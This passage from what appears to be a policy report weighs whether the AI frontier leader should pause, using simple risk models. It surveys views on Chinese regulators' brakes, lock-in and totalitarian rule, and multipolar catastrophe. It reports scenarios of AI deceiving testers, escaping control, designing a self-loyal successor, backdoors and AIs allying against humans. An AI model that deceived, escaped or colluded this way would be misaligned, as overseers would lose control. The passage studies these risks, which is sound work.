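The case for expecting more caution from Beijing can rest on self-interest alone. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure nobody can challenge it, so it has a strong motive to prevent a machine from doing so. Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese politics, made this argument to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. He pointed to a speech at Davos in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for cybersecurity, warned against going all out on AI before knowing where the brakes are. Shih thinks the party fears that somebody, abroad or within its own ranks, will use AI to take its power. He expects it to place people who can halt an AI system in agencies and companies.

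Shih is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its systems down. He infers this because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do so.

But when asked what would make them pull it, he gave the example of a system that spread material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it. That is a brake on what a system publishes, and someone watching for forbidden content might not notice a model that was deceiving its testers. The Asia Society account also describes Chinese regulators as focused mainly on politically sensitive content, and much less on systems that could escape human control. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that advanced AI could escape control but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely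 in the near term.

The main objection is that officials under authoritarian regimes hide bad news. An inspector who reports a fault in a prestigious project may get the blame for delaying it, so he has reason to accept a superficial repair. The Soviet handling of Chernobyl is the usual example. An American engineer whose managers ignore a warning can take it to a newspaper, at some personal risk, whereas a Chinese engineer has to persuade his superiors, which works only if they want to know about the problem and can understand it.

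Concealment also happens outside dictatorships. Anthropic's old policy gave its staff a reason to avoid an unwelcome finding. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that in both Washington and Beijing, the people with authority over AI lack the skill to evaluate frontier models, and those who have the skill often lack the authority.

The Chinese state can probably halt development more easily than an American company can, because it can order all its developers to stop at once. It is much less certain that it would learn in time that it needed to. There is good evidence that the Party wants to control what AI publishes, but little to suggest that it is preparing for an AI that resists control. That makes it hard to justify setting *v* well below *h*.

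The table shows how much these disagreements affect the case for pausing. It keeps the moderate's other assumptions from the earlier calculation (*w* = 0.8, *h* = 0.3, *x* = 0.3). The two right-hand columns differ in how safe pausing makes the leader.

| Rival's chance of losing control | Pause if r is below (leader's risk falls to 10%) | Pause if r is below (leader's risk falls to 20%) |
|---|---|---|
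| 20% (a state that brakes harder) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 30% (the builder makes no difference) | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 40% (a less careful rival) | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 60% (a reckless rival) | 0.46 | 0.35 |

A more dangerous rival makes pausing less attractive, as Anthropic argues, but the effect is moderate. If the rival's risk doubles from 30 to 60 per cent, the break-even value falls from 0.59 to 0.46. It falls as much if the rival's risk stays at 30 per cent but the pause lowers the leader's risk by only half as much.

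### What each side does with the time

The most obvious gain from a pause is that research could catch up with the models. Anthropic's experience testing its models for biological weapons risk shows how far research has fallen behind. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to establish that it was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that Anthropic has more powerful models by the time they finish. If training halted, researchers could complete a slow experiment while the model they were testing was still the best available.

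The paused developer would lack stronger models to study. Some problems may appear only in systems that can plan over long periods or reliably tell when someone is testing them, and work on weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones. Anthropic's warning that a responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research is exaggerated for a pause of a few months, since the developer would keep its existing models and most of its staff. The warning becomes more convincing as the pause lengthens. The paused developer could partly make up for the loss by studying models whose weights rivals publish, but it would know less about them than about models it had trained itself.

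The time gained by pausing does not make AI safer by itself, particularly if a government halts training without funding alignment research, or a company moves its safety staff to improving the product it already sells.

The rival might take more care once the pressure on it eased, or less if it saw a chance to win. Karnofsky believes that several companies not far behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He doesn't think the industry today is well described as a prisoner's dilemma in which every company would like to slow down but is afraid to.

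The form of the pause probably affects how the rival responds. If the halt has a fixed end date, the rival knows how many months it has to get ahead, which encourages it to hurry. An open-ended halt gives the rival less reason to hurry, but the leader may lose its lead altogether. The leader can also publish what it learns about safety during the pause, so that a rival that finishes first at least has better methods available, though this helps only if the rival is willing to spend time using them.

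### Pausing early or late

A lead is the time the leader can stop without losing its place. On the earlier figures, a six-month halt would leave America with a lead of only one to four months. If AI systems then became able to run their own research or deceive their testers, the leader would want to stop and examine them but would have little time to do so. The earlier pause would have produced a close race when both sides most needed time for alignment. For people who fear loss of control, this is the strongest reason to oppose an early pause by one side. Bostrom's case for a brief pause just before full deployment also supports waiting.

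Supporters of pausing early can reply that a leader with several times its rival's computing power could regain some of its lost lead after resuming, if the dangerous stage were still far enough away. The pause also might not make the race closer. The rival might pull so far ahead that it had room to be careful, or it might stop as well, or slow down because it had depended on copying the leader. Opponents answer that a follower slows most at the start of a pause, when slowing does the least good, and that the gap still closes.

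Some supporters of pausing ask how people would feel if China were the one to stop alone. Most Americans would surely welcome it, so those who think an American pause would be dangerous have to explain the difference. They can answer that China is behind, so its pause would widen the American lead, while an American pause would narrow it. But this answer applies only while the United States stays ahead, and it assumes that the United States would use a wider lead to be careful.

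*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, illustrates a late pause. In the autumn of 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo showing signs that the leading American company's AI is disloyal, while China is about two months behind. A committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to continue. In one ending, it continues, the AI designs a successor loyal to itself, and within a few years the machines kill everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds a system whose reasoning people can read. The government gives the leading company the computing power of its American competitors, which protects the company's lead over China. The Chinese AI is still disloyal to its makers, and the American AI ends up bargaining with it.

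The story shows what a late pause requires. The committee gets a clear warning while the system is still weak enough to shut down, and it has a two-month lead over its rivals. Without the memo, it would have had no particular reason to stop in October instead of July or December. The story isn't evidence that a late pause would work, because its writers chose what everybody would notice and when.

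Nobody has found a reliable way to recognise the dangerous stage. Anthropic expected its capability thresholds to give clear warnings, but it found a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly come close to a threshold and nobody could tell whether they had crossed it. In May 2025 it switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they were meant to reduce was high.

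The threshold for AI that automates AI research is the most relevant one to a late pause, but it has been even harder to define. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, merged the two parts in February 2026, and changed the definition again in April and July. It is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which Anthropic concedes "has proven difficult to operationalize". Crossing it would also trigger the company's remaining promise to delay when it is well ahead. A developer that intends to pause at the right time therefore cannot yet define when that is. Karnofsky thinks such a developer will probably come to believe its systems are dangerous well before it can convince anyone else.

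A leader that cannot tell when to pause may stop too soon and waste its lead, or too late and lose control. Wasting the lead is the worse mistake for someone who puts the risk of a race at 5 per cent, but for someone who puts it at 95 per cent, stopping too late is far worse and pausing a year early does little harm by comparison. People between the two have some reason to slow a little now and keep most of the lead in reserve. They would still need to settle beforehand what evidence would make them use the rest, because by then the system would be at its most valuable and the company or government that owned it would have the strongest motive to find the evidence inconclusive.

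## How bad would a rival's lasting power be, compared with extinction?

People who hesitate to use up a lead mostly fear what a rival would do after overtaking them. The calculations so far counted this outcome as either 0.3 of an extinction or zero, with no argument for either figure. The monopoly weight *x* is an expected loss, so it depends on both how likely a rival with an obedient superintelligence would be to rule everyone permanently and how bad that would be.

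### From a lead to a monopoly

In the dominance doctrine, a lasting monopoly depends on four steps: automated research widens the lead, the lead becomes military superiority, the leader disarms everyone else, and the leader keeps control indefinitely. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four is 24 per cent. At 90 per cent per step, it is 66 per cent. People who find every step plausible can therefore still disagree widely about how likely a lasting monopoly is.

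Anthropic's essay *2028* (May 2026) argues for concern by describing two scenarios. In one, Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American companies release in 2028. In the other, Washington does nothing, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing adopts them in its economy, army and security services faster than the democracies do. Much of Anthropic's concern is about automated repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch and punish dissenters, which limited how far they could go, and AI may remove that limit.

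Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because the policies it recommends would keep chips from its Chinese competitors, stop them from copying its models and help American companies sell theirs abroad. Its account of repression may still be right. But its bad scenario is near-parity between the two countries, not Chinese rule over the world, and Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it wrongly suggests a finish line. The scenario Anthropic hopes for, in which the American lead keeps growing and reinforces itself, is closer to a monopoly.

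In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any lead would grow large enough to be decisive. A state with the thirtieth generation of AI might overpower one with the fifteenth, but perhaps not one with the twenty-ninth. Advancing the frontier may be harder than catching up with it, and a follower can also distil or steal the leader's models, or sabotage its data centres. They acknowledge that none of this is conclusive. If AI systems kept finding more efficient ways to train their successors, a lead could grow quickly without more chips or data.

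If China overtook the United States during an American pause, the United States would still have several times as much computing power. China would have to make its lead impossible to overcome before the Americans noticed and resumed development.

Scott Alexander is more sceptical still in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5. He argues that nobody won the electricity race or the car race in any sense that matters now. Edison and Ford got rich, but other countries copied the technology and the balance of power stayed roughly the same. Nuclear weapons were different because countries without them had no slightly weaker substitute, whereas a country without stealth bombers still has bombers that are easier to detect. Alexander expects AI to resemble stealth bombers unless it can improve itself so fast that a six-month lead becomes unbridgeable overnight. In that case he expects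 the builder to lose control, for much the same reason that Katzke and Futerman give. He objects to people who dismiss alignment on the grounds that AI is an ordinary technology but still insist on winning the race.

The objection is fair, but there are many possibilities between the car and the overnight explosion. Steamships and machine guns eventually spread around the world, but the European states that had them conquered most of Africa before that happened. A country might be able to use a lead of two or three years to stop others from catching up.

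The connection between speed and control lowers *x*, because *x* applies only where the rival keeps control. Suppose explosive and gradual progress are equally likely, and the rival would lose control in 70 per cent of the explosive cases and 10 per cent of the gradual ones. Its overall risk of losing control is then 40 per cent, which is the moderate's figure. But only a quarter of the cases in which it keeps control are explosive. If a monopoly requires explosive progress, a rival that keeps control therefore has at most a 25 per cent chance of achieving one, although the chance of explosive progress is 50 per cent.

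Military superiority also takes more than software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who infer from the history of general-purpose technologies that states are unlikely to turn AI into military dominance quickly. Military strength still depends largely on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and the robots that might mass-produce them are improving slowly. Anthropic, however, expects a state to field new abilities in hacking, targeting or steering drone swarms within weeks. Both views may be right, because hacking doesn't require factories. Mass-producing weapons might also be less of an obstacle for China, the world's largest manufacturer, than for the United States.

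States with nuclear weapons would be the hardest to disarm, because an attacker has to disable nearly all the weapons at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might help by locating missiles and submarines, or by directing autonomous weapons against command centres before anyone could respond. They present this more as a nuclear war risk than as a way to win. A government that only suspected its rival had this ability might keep its missiles ready to launch on an ambiguous warning. A bid for monopoly could therefore end in a nuclear exchange, and *x* should include that risk too.

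Much stronger powers have often failed to subdue weak opponents. Mateusz, who wrote *Counter considerations on AI arms races* for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The few inhabitants of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have also violently repelled attempts at contact with only stone-age technology. But these examples concern what a power can impose at an "acceptable moral cost". A modern army could easily conquer North Sentinel if it were willing to kill the islanders. A government that cared less about casualties would therefore need a smaller advantage. Stopping other states from building AI is also easier than governing them.

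China might not want to dominate the world. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery separates three fears that people often confuse: that China would overthrow other governments, that the world would come to admire and copy its system, and that nobody could ever remove the Communist Party from power in China. Panickssery finds little evidence for the first. China has one foreign military base, while the United States has over 700. China also spends half as large a share of its national income on its military as the United States does, and promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

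The main objection appears in Panickssery's own addendum. A European in 1895 could have dismissed the threat from American industrialisation on the same grounds, because the United States had almost no army and had hardly left its own continent. One reader replied that China would obviously take over the world if it could do so with almost no risk or effort. That isn't obvious, but a government's restraint under today's constraints is weak evidence of how it would behave without them. Even an unambitious government might shut down foreign AI programmes because it feared what they would build.

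AI could keep the Chinese Communist Party in power permanently over about a sixth of humanity, even if the rest of the world stayed independent. This could happen even if China did not win the AI race, so the United States would not necessarily prevent it by racing.

### Could anyone keep power for good?

Totalitarian governments have not lasted long so far. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao. The economist Bryan Caplan asked at Econlib (2005) whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or whether the world has been lucky.

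Caplan's answer centred on succession. A dictator's heirs may not share his zeal, particularly if they have seen that people in freer countries live better. A state can shut out those influences, but then it falls behind its rivals. If no freer countries were left, it would no longer face that dilemma. Caplan therefore saw movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that helped with succession as the main technological danger. He also warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes might bring about lasting dictatorship. Anyone designing a worldwide AI pause with intrusive enforcement should take that warning seriously.

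In a passage he reproduced at Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last a thousand or more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers the risk much lower, but it treats his estimate as one of perpetual totalitarianism, which is a stronger claim than he made. Neither view provides a value for *x*, because both cover every possible route to tyranny, whereas *x* assumes a rival already controls a superintelligence.

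In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AI that can do any task as well and as cheaply as a human, and ask whether an institution with uncontested military and economic power could use such AI to last. *Stable totalitarianism*, a more recent overview, lists outside force, internal resistance and drifting values as the causes that ended past totalitarian regimes. *AGI and Lock-in* explains how AI could remove each of them. A world government has no neighbours to invade it or tempt its people with a different way of life. Machines do not grow old, and if their goals match the ruler's, they will not mutiny as soldiers sometimes do. The ruling power would also be so far ahead that no new invention would let a challenger overtake it.

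To keep its values from drifting, such an institution could store AI systems that embodied them in many places and correct any copying errors. For difficult decisions, it could start up fresh copies that had not had time to change, brief them in different ways and let them vote. It could also forbid any line of thought that tended to alter the machines' values, even if this meant ending philosophy or technological progress. The paper concludes that such an institution could last for millions of years and plausibly trillions, though with less confidence about preventing drift than about preserving information.

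They argue that permanent rule is feasible, not that it is likely. Permanent rule would require a very good solution to the alignment problem, and the argument assumes dominance, so it supports only the last of the four steps. The evidence on succession is mixed. They mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, which implies that most dictators fall for other reasons. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that technology such as the internet and encrypted messages can also help rebels, although he sees a credible chance that the balance will shift towards control.

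A ruler could secure a few decades of stability, then a few centuries, and decide later which values to make permanent. This would leave time for a change of heart, but it also means opponents might have no obvious moment to rally.

### What would people lose?

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists an unrecoverable dystopia beside extinction and permanent collapse as a way for humanity to lose its potential. In such a world, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". How this compares with extinction depends on how bad people's lives would be, whether anyone could ever change the system, and how much of what humanity might have achieved would remain possible. These factors can vary independently, since a cruel regime might end after thirty years while a comfortable one might last forever and prevent most of what humanity could have achieved.

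Alexander expects life under a secure ruler to be fairly good. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. With more wealth than anyone could use, a ruler who was not a sadist could let people enjoy it. Alexander concludes that a change of ruler is not worth trading against humanity's chance of survival, which puts *x* close to 0.

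The history of totalitarianism suggests that life under a rival's lasting power could be brutal. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan writes that brutal governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. They used it mainly to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler with obedient machines would not need human servants but might still want believers. He would also have less reason to treat people well, since he would no longer depend on them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Still, most of the 1.4 billion people who live under the Chinese Communist Party today would surely rather live under it than die, so it is hard to argue from the quality of daily life alone that a rival's lasting power would be nearly as bad as extinction (*x* near 1).

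For someone who counts only people now alive, the loss from extinction is the rest of about eight billion lives. A rival's rule would instead take away some of those people's freedom, safety and happiness. If that loss came to a fifth of the value of their remaining lives, *x* would be 0.2. Whether the regime outlasted them would not change *x*, unless medicine also ended ageing. People who hold this view can still care a great deal about extinction. Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* notes that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify a focus on the largest AI risks, without any special concern for the distant future.

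If future generations count, the comparison depends heavily on how long the rival's power lasts. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) roughly estimates 100 trillion future lives, assuming that eight billion people at a time live for 80 years each over a million years. Over that span, a thousand-year tyranny that gave way to a healthy society would destroy about a thousandth as much future value as extinction, even if life under it were worth nothing. But a permanent regime that held humanity to a tenth of its potential would destroy nine-tenths as much, even if it kept everyone comfortable.

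The table gives illustrative values of *x* for two such regimes. The harsh one halves the value of each life, and the comfortable one reduces the value of the lives of people now alive by a tenth.

| Rival's rule | *x*, counting only people now alive | *x*, counting all generations |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh for 1,000 years, then recovery | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Comfortable forever, most potential wasted | 0.1 | 0.9 |

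Anyone who values self-government beyond its effect on happiness would put these figures higher. Figures above 1 are also possible. 80,000 Hours allows that a perpetual dystopia might be worse than extinction, and adds that a regime might oppress simulated minds more easily, because it could reset them to a point before they escaped its control.

### A monopoly at home

If the home side wins and keeps control of its superintelligence, it may still end up with rulers whom nobody can remove. Amadori and colleagues fear that hidden backdoors could lead to this, and *Here Are The Pathways* lists other routes: openly loyal AI systems, better surveillance and successful alignment with bad values. Mateusz worries that even without a coup, victory would concentrate power in a small ruling class, such as the US government and allied developers, and that this power might corrupt them. Anthropic's argument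 about repression also applies here, because an American president with machines to enforce his orders would no longer have to worry that soldiers and police officers might refuse illegal ones.

The useful measure of *x* is therefore how much worse the rival's rule would be than a home victory, as a share of how much worse extinction would be. If *y* is the expected loss from a home victory in which the leader keeps control, the earlier formulas still work with this value in place of *x*:

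Adjusted x = (x − y) / (1 − y)

Suppose the rival's rule would be 0.3 times as bad as extinction, and there is an even chance that a home victory would lead to rule just as bad. Then *y* is 0.15, and the adjusted weight is about 0.18.

Few people in democracies would expect their own country's victory to turn out as badly as a rival's. Elections, courts, newspapers and competing companies give the public some chance of stopping a takeover before it is complete. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that one moral argument for an American victory assumes that liberal democracies are much less likely to abuse such power. It is hard to judge from the past how much less likely they are, because no democracy has held that kind of power.

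The comparison also depends on who is making it. A Brazilian or an Indian might see little difference between two foreign monopolies, while a Chinese dissident might see a larger difference than most Americans do.

### How much weight would change the decision?

The moderate's figures from the earlier model (*w* = 0.8, *h* = 0.3, *h′* = 0.1, *v* = 0.4) show how much can depend on *x*. If the rival has a 60 per cent chance of finishing during the pause (*r* = 0.6), the two losses are:

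Loss from racing = 0.32 + 0.12x

Loss from pausing = 0.28 + 0.36x

If a rival's rule adds no loss (*x* = 0), pausing is better by 0.04. Raising *x* adds three times as much to the loss from pausing as to the loss from racing, because the rival finishes and keeps control in 36 per cent of cases after a pause and 12 per cent in a race. The two losses are equal when *x* is 0.04 / 0.24, or one sixth, so pausing is better below that value and racing is better above it.

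The threshold moves quickly as the rival's chance of finishing changes:

| Rival's chance of finishing (*r*) | Pause if *x* is below |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |

Values can change the answer only when *r* is between about 0.38 and 0.73, which are the moderate's break-even points for *x* = 1 and *x* = 0.

Two people could accept the moderate's probabilities, put *r* at 0.6, and agree on what a rival would do with its power, but still disagree about whether to pause because one counts only people now alive and the other counts all generations. If they expect a thousand years of harsh rule followed by recovery, the first should race (*x* = 0.5) and the second should pause (*x* = 0.0005). If they expect comfortable rule that never ends, the first should pause (*x* = 0.1) and the second should race (*x* = 0.9). More evidence about China or AI would not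 settle this disagreement.

People who agree about how bad a monopoly would be can also reach different values of *x*. Someone who considers it half as bad as extinction and gives each of the four steps a 70 per cent chance gets an *x* of 0.12, and should pause. At 90 per cent per step, *x* is 0.33, and racing is better. Both figures are probably somewhat low, because a rival could do great harm without completing all four steps.

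The comparison matters less for the optimist and the pessimist in the same model. With *r* at 0.6, the optimist should race even if *x* is 0, and the pessimist should pause unless the rival's rule would be more than nine times as bad as extinction. The moderate, however, does need to make the comparison. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in a footnote that extinction might be substantially worse than an adversary's dominance, but they leave this possibility out of their payoffs.

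### Does lock-in count as an existential risk?

Under Ord's definition, whether a regime counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what humanity's prospects would be when it ended. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he explains that a dystopia need not last for millions of years to qualify. It counts if humanity would come out of it much more likely to collapse or die out than to recover its potential. If all the chances of success were still open, the regime would have been only "a dark age". Caplan's thousand-year tyranny could be either an existential catastrophe or a dark age under this definition.

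Permanence is not always bad. *AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in neutrally, as an event that sharply narrows how some important feature of the future could turn out. Extinction would be an example, but so would a lasting guarantee of basic human rights, and some permanence of this kind may be necessary to keep worse values from taking over later. An Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry edited by Pablo (2023) notes that the same world may be a dystopia under one moral theory but not another. Ord has a category for dystopias that their inhabitants want. A liberal might see a prosperous, conformist world with contented citizens as a catastrophe, while a Party official might see it as a success.

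Someone who wants to know only whether a pause reduces existential risk can count every existential catastrophe equally. *x* then becomes the chance that a rival who kept control would cause one. In the moderate's case, with *r* at 0.6, pausing lowers the total risk slightly, from 33.2 to 31.6 per cent, if that chance is 10 per cent. If it is 30 per cent, pausing raises the total risk from 35.6 to 38.8 per cent. This method ignores a century of tyranny from which humanity fully recovers, so a pause could reduce existential risk and still be a bad choice for the people who had to live through that century.

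## Do the claims still hold if several superintelligences exist?

So far, this report has compared two outcomes with a single winner: extinction caused by an AI that nobody controls, and a lasting monopoly held by a rival that nobody can resist. In a multipolar scenario, several actors or AI systems hold comparable power instead, which could happen if nobody's lead proved decisive.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a world of many AIs with a "singleton", a single AI that can rearrange everything as it likes, so that the future depends entirely on how its makers aligned it. A world of many AIs can be an oligopoly, in which a few AIs compete in a fairly stable balance, or "fully diluted", in which vast numbers interact. An American and a Chinese superintelligence would be an oligopoly. People's safety would then depend on how the two systems dealt with each other as well as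 on whether each obeyed its owners.

### One test for both fears

To take over the world, an escaped AI would have to overpower every army, company and AI that opposed it. A government using an obedient AI would have to do the same. Anyone who thinks competing powers would prevent one of these takeovers should therefore explain why they wouldn't also prevent the other.

It is easy to fail this test, for example by dismissing the danger of Chinese rule because American AI would never be far enough behind to be helpless, while expecting the first AI that escapes to defeat everyone. Someone would also fail by relying on well-behaved AIs to catch the bad ones while insisting that America is lost if China finishes a few months earlier. Amadori and colleagues describe two groups that pass, one that expects dominance and one that expects extinction. Both think a small lead would become unbeatable,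 which could happen whether or not the leading AI obeyed anyone.

The two dangers can reasonably be treated differently. Competing powers might prevent a monopoly but not extinction, because killing everyone may be easier than ruling them. An AI that did not care about survivors might need to get only one weapon past its opponents' defences, while a government wants to keep its own people and territory intact. It is also possible that competing powers could stop a rogue AI but not a hostile state. A rogue AI starts without land, an army or legal standing, and every government has a reason to help hunt it down. A hostile state has all three, and other states may hesitate to attack a nuclear power over something they only suspect.

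These differences can change the decision to pause. For the moderate in the earlier model, with *x* at 0.3, pausing was better if the rival's chance of finishing was below 0.53. If competing powers averted half of all AI takeovers and half of all monopolies, every loss in the model would halve and the break-even value would stay at 0.53. It would rise to 0.61 if they averted half the monopolies but no takeovers, and fall to 0.44 if they averted half the takeovers but no monopolies. So the claim that other powers will keep things in check is not, by itself, a reason to pause or to race. This calculation assumes that the checks work equally well after a pause, which is doubtful because the pausing side is one of the powers that would do the checking.

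### Catastrophe without a winner

Competition between powers could also cause a catastrophe. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells several stories of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the main one, companies adopt AI software that recommends management decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and firms that keep humans in charge fall behind. The most automated firms increasingly trade with one another, and together they come to run mines, construction, power supply and robotic factories.

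Critch calls this network the "production web". It needs nothing from outside and sells people so many cheap goods that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans die out.

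Nobody in the story seizes power, and changing the details makes little difference. Critch retells it with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators trying harder to keep up. In the last version, countries with loose rules attract the automated firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. He calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues if one participant drops out and does not depend on who plays which part. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person rejoins them. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member.

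This is a direct argument against relying on a one-sided pause. If one company stopped, another would supply the management software, and if all American companies stopped, Chinese ones could. Critch thinks aligning or shutting down a particular AI or company will not be enough to stop such a process. He also wants to reduce the competitive pressure, which would require rules that bind every competitor.

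Critics have asked where the firms' harmful aims come from. A firm whose AI served its shareholders would automate just as thoroughly and trade just as fast, but it would have no reason to starve its owners. In Critch's story, the firms' true objectives are opaque numbers left over from training for business success, so the story does include an alignment failure, spread across many systems. But even obedient AIs could ruin a shared resource, because each firm's owners would get all the profit from its pollution and suffer only part of the harm. Governments limit such harms today, and they would have to keep doing so when firms act much faster than governments do.

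Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why governments might fail, or stop trying. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. About 60 per cent of American national output goes to workers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, workers lose that income and have less to spend, so the economy responds less to what they want. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which speeds up the change.

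The state's incentives would also change, because a government that lived off AI profits and kept order with machines would no longer depend on its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers or police. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to oil states, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't rely on them for revenue. Culture would lose a safeguard too. In the past, an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, but AIs could now keep it going.

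When a healthy part of society tries to correct the others, the correction can backfire. The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to share out the profits of AI, but citizens would then live on payments from a government that no longer needed them. They might grow richer at first while losing influence, and later be unable to afford land and energy that machines could use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction or something similar even if each AI did what its designers intended, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan to stop it. Kulveit's co-authors include David Krueger, the campaigner for a conditional pause.

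Rivalry between states drives this process, because a country that keeps humans in charge of defence or economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI dangers by type, classes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. Much of the remedy it proposes comes after development, in how societies introduce AI and support people who lose their jobs. A halt to training would not stop businesses and governments from adopting existing models more widely. It could give institutions time to adapt before stronger models arrived, but a country that used the time to protect human jobs would still have to compete with one that did not.

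In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do long before it happens, much as depositors who fear that a bank will fail can ruin a sound one by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI might therefore slow or reverse its spread. This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable. But Jedlička also predicts serious social conflict, and he expects different political systems to adopt AI at different speeds. If resistance succeeded in one country and failed in its rival, the first would be in much the same position as a country that had paused alone.

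### Do more builders mean more danger?

If a single escaped superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, each additional builder may add another chance of disaster. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of losing control. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* builders fails is:

Risk = 1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

If each builder has a 20 per cent chance of losing control and failures are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 36 per cent with two builders and 67 per cent with five. If the same flaw affects all of them, either everyone loses control or nobody does, and the risk stays at 20 per cent however many build. If these two cases are equally likely, the risk with five builders is about 44 per cent.

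The answer changes again if an AI still under control can stop one that has escaped, because catastrophe then requires every builder to lose control of its AI.

| Builders | Independent failures, one is enough | Independent failures, all must fail | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% | 20% |

Having AIs fail independently of one another is therefore bad if nobody can stop an escaped AI, but good if somebody can. The hope that AIs will police one another depends on them failing for different reasons.

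How often failures coincide depends largely on how much the developers share. The leading ones train similar kinds of model on much the same text and refine them with reinforcement learning, and none has a proven method of alignment. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can make a controllable superintelligence this way, the problem is the shared method, and one more developer using it adds little risk. Copying also makes shared failures more likely, because a stolen model has all the flaws of the original and a distilled one may have some of them. But a rushed deadline or a training mistake at one company need not affect the others.

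Kulveit and colleagues describe a small example of a flaw shared between models. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a volatile and occasionally hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Llama 3.1. Sydney did little harm, and imitating a character is very different from escaping control, but the case shows that a pattern can pass from one company's model to another's without anyone intending it.

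If each builder has a 20 per cent chance of failure, failures are independent, and one failure is enough for catastrophe, a pause by one of two builders cuts the total risk from 36 to 20 per cent while the pause lasts. If that builder then returns with its own risk reduced to 10 per cent, the total is 28 per cent. With five builders, a pause by one cuts the total only from 67 to 59 per cent.

If all the builders' AIs always fail together, one builder pausing does not by itself change the risk. The pause helps only if it produces safety methods that the other builders adopt, but it could then help a great deal, because those methods would lower everyone's risk at once. If a controlled AI can stop a rogue one, however, having one builder instead of two raises the risk from 4 to 20 per cent.

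A pause might also make AI failures less likely to coincide. Without new American models to copy, Chinese developers would have to rely more on their own methods. This would reduce risk if American and Chinese AIs could restrain each other, but increase it if any single escape were fatal.

### Would AIs check one another?

The 4 per cent in the table is based on the assumption that a superintelligence under control would always stop one that had escaped. Some people go further and hope that AIs would restrain one another even if nobody had reliably aligned any of them. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* rejects a plan based on this hope, in which the makers of many similarly capable AIs try to play them off against each other. The case for the plan is that the AIs have no loyalty to one another, so an AI that had to betray somebody might well betray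 another AI, and that humans could improve the odds further by choosing where and under what conditions to run each system.

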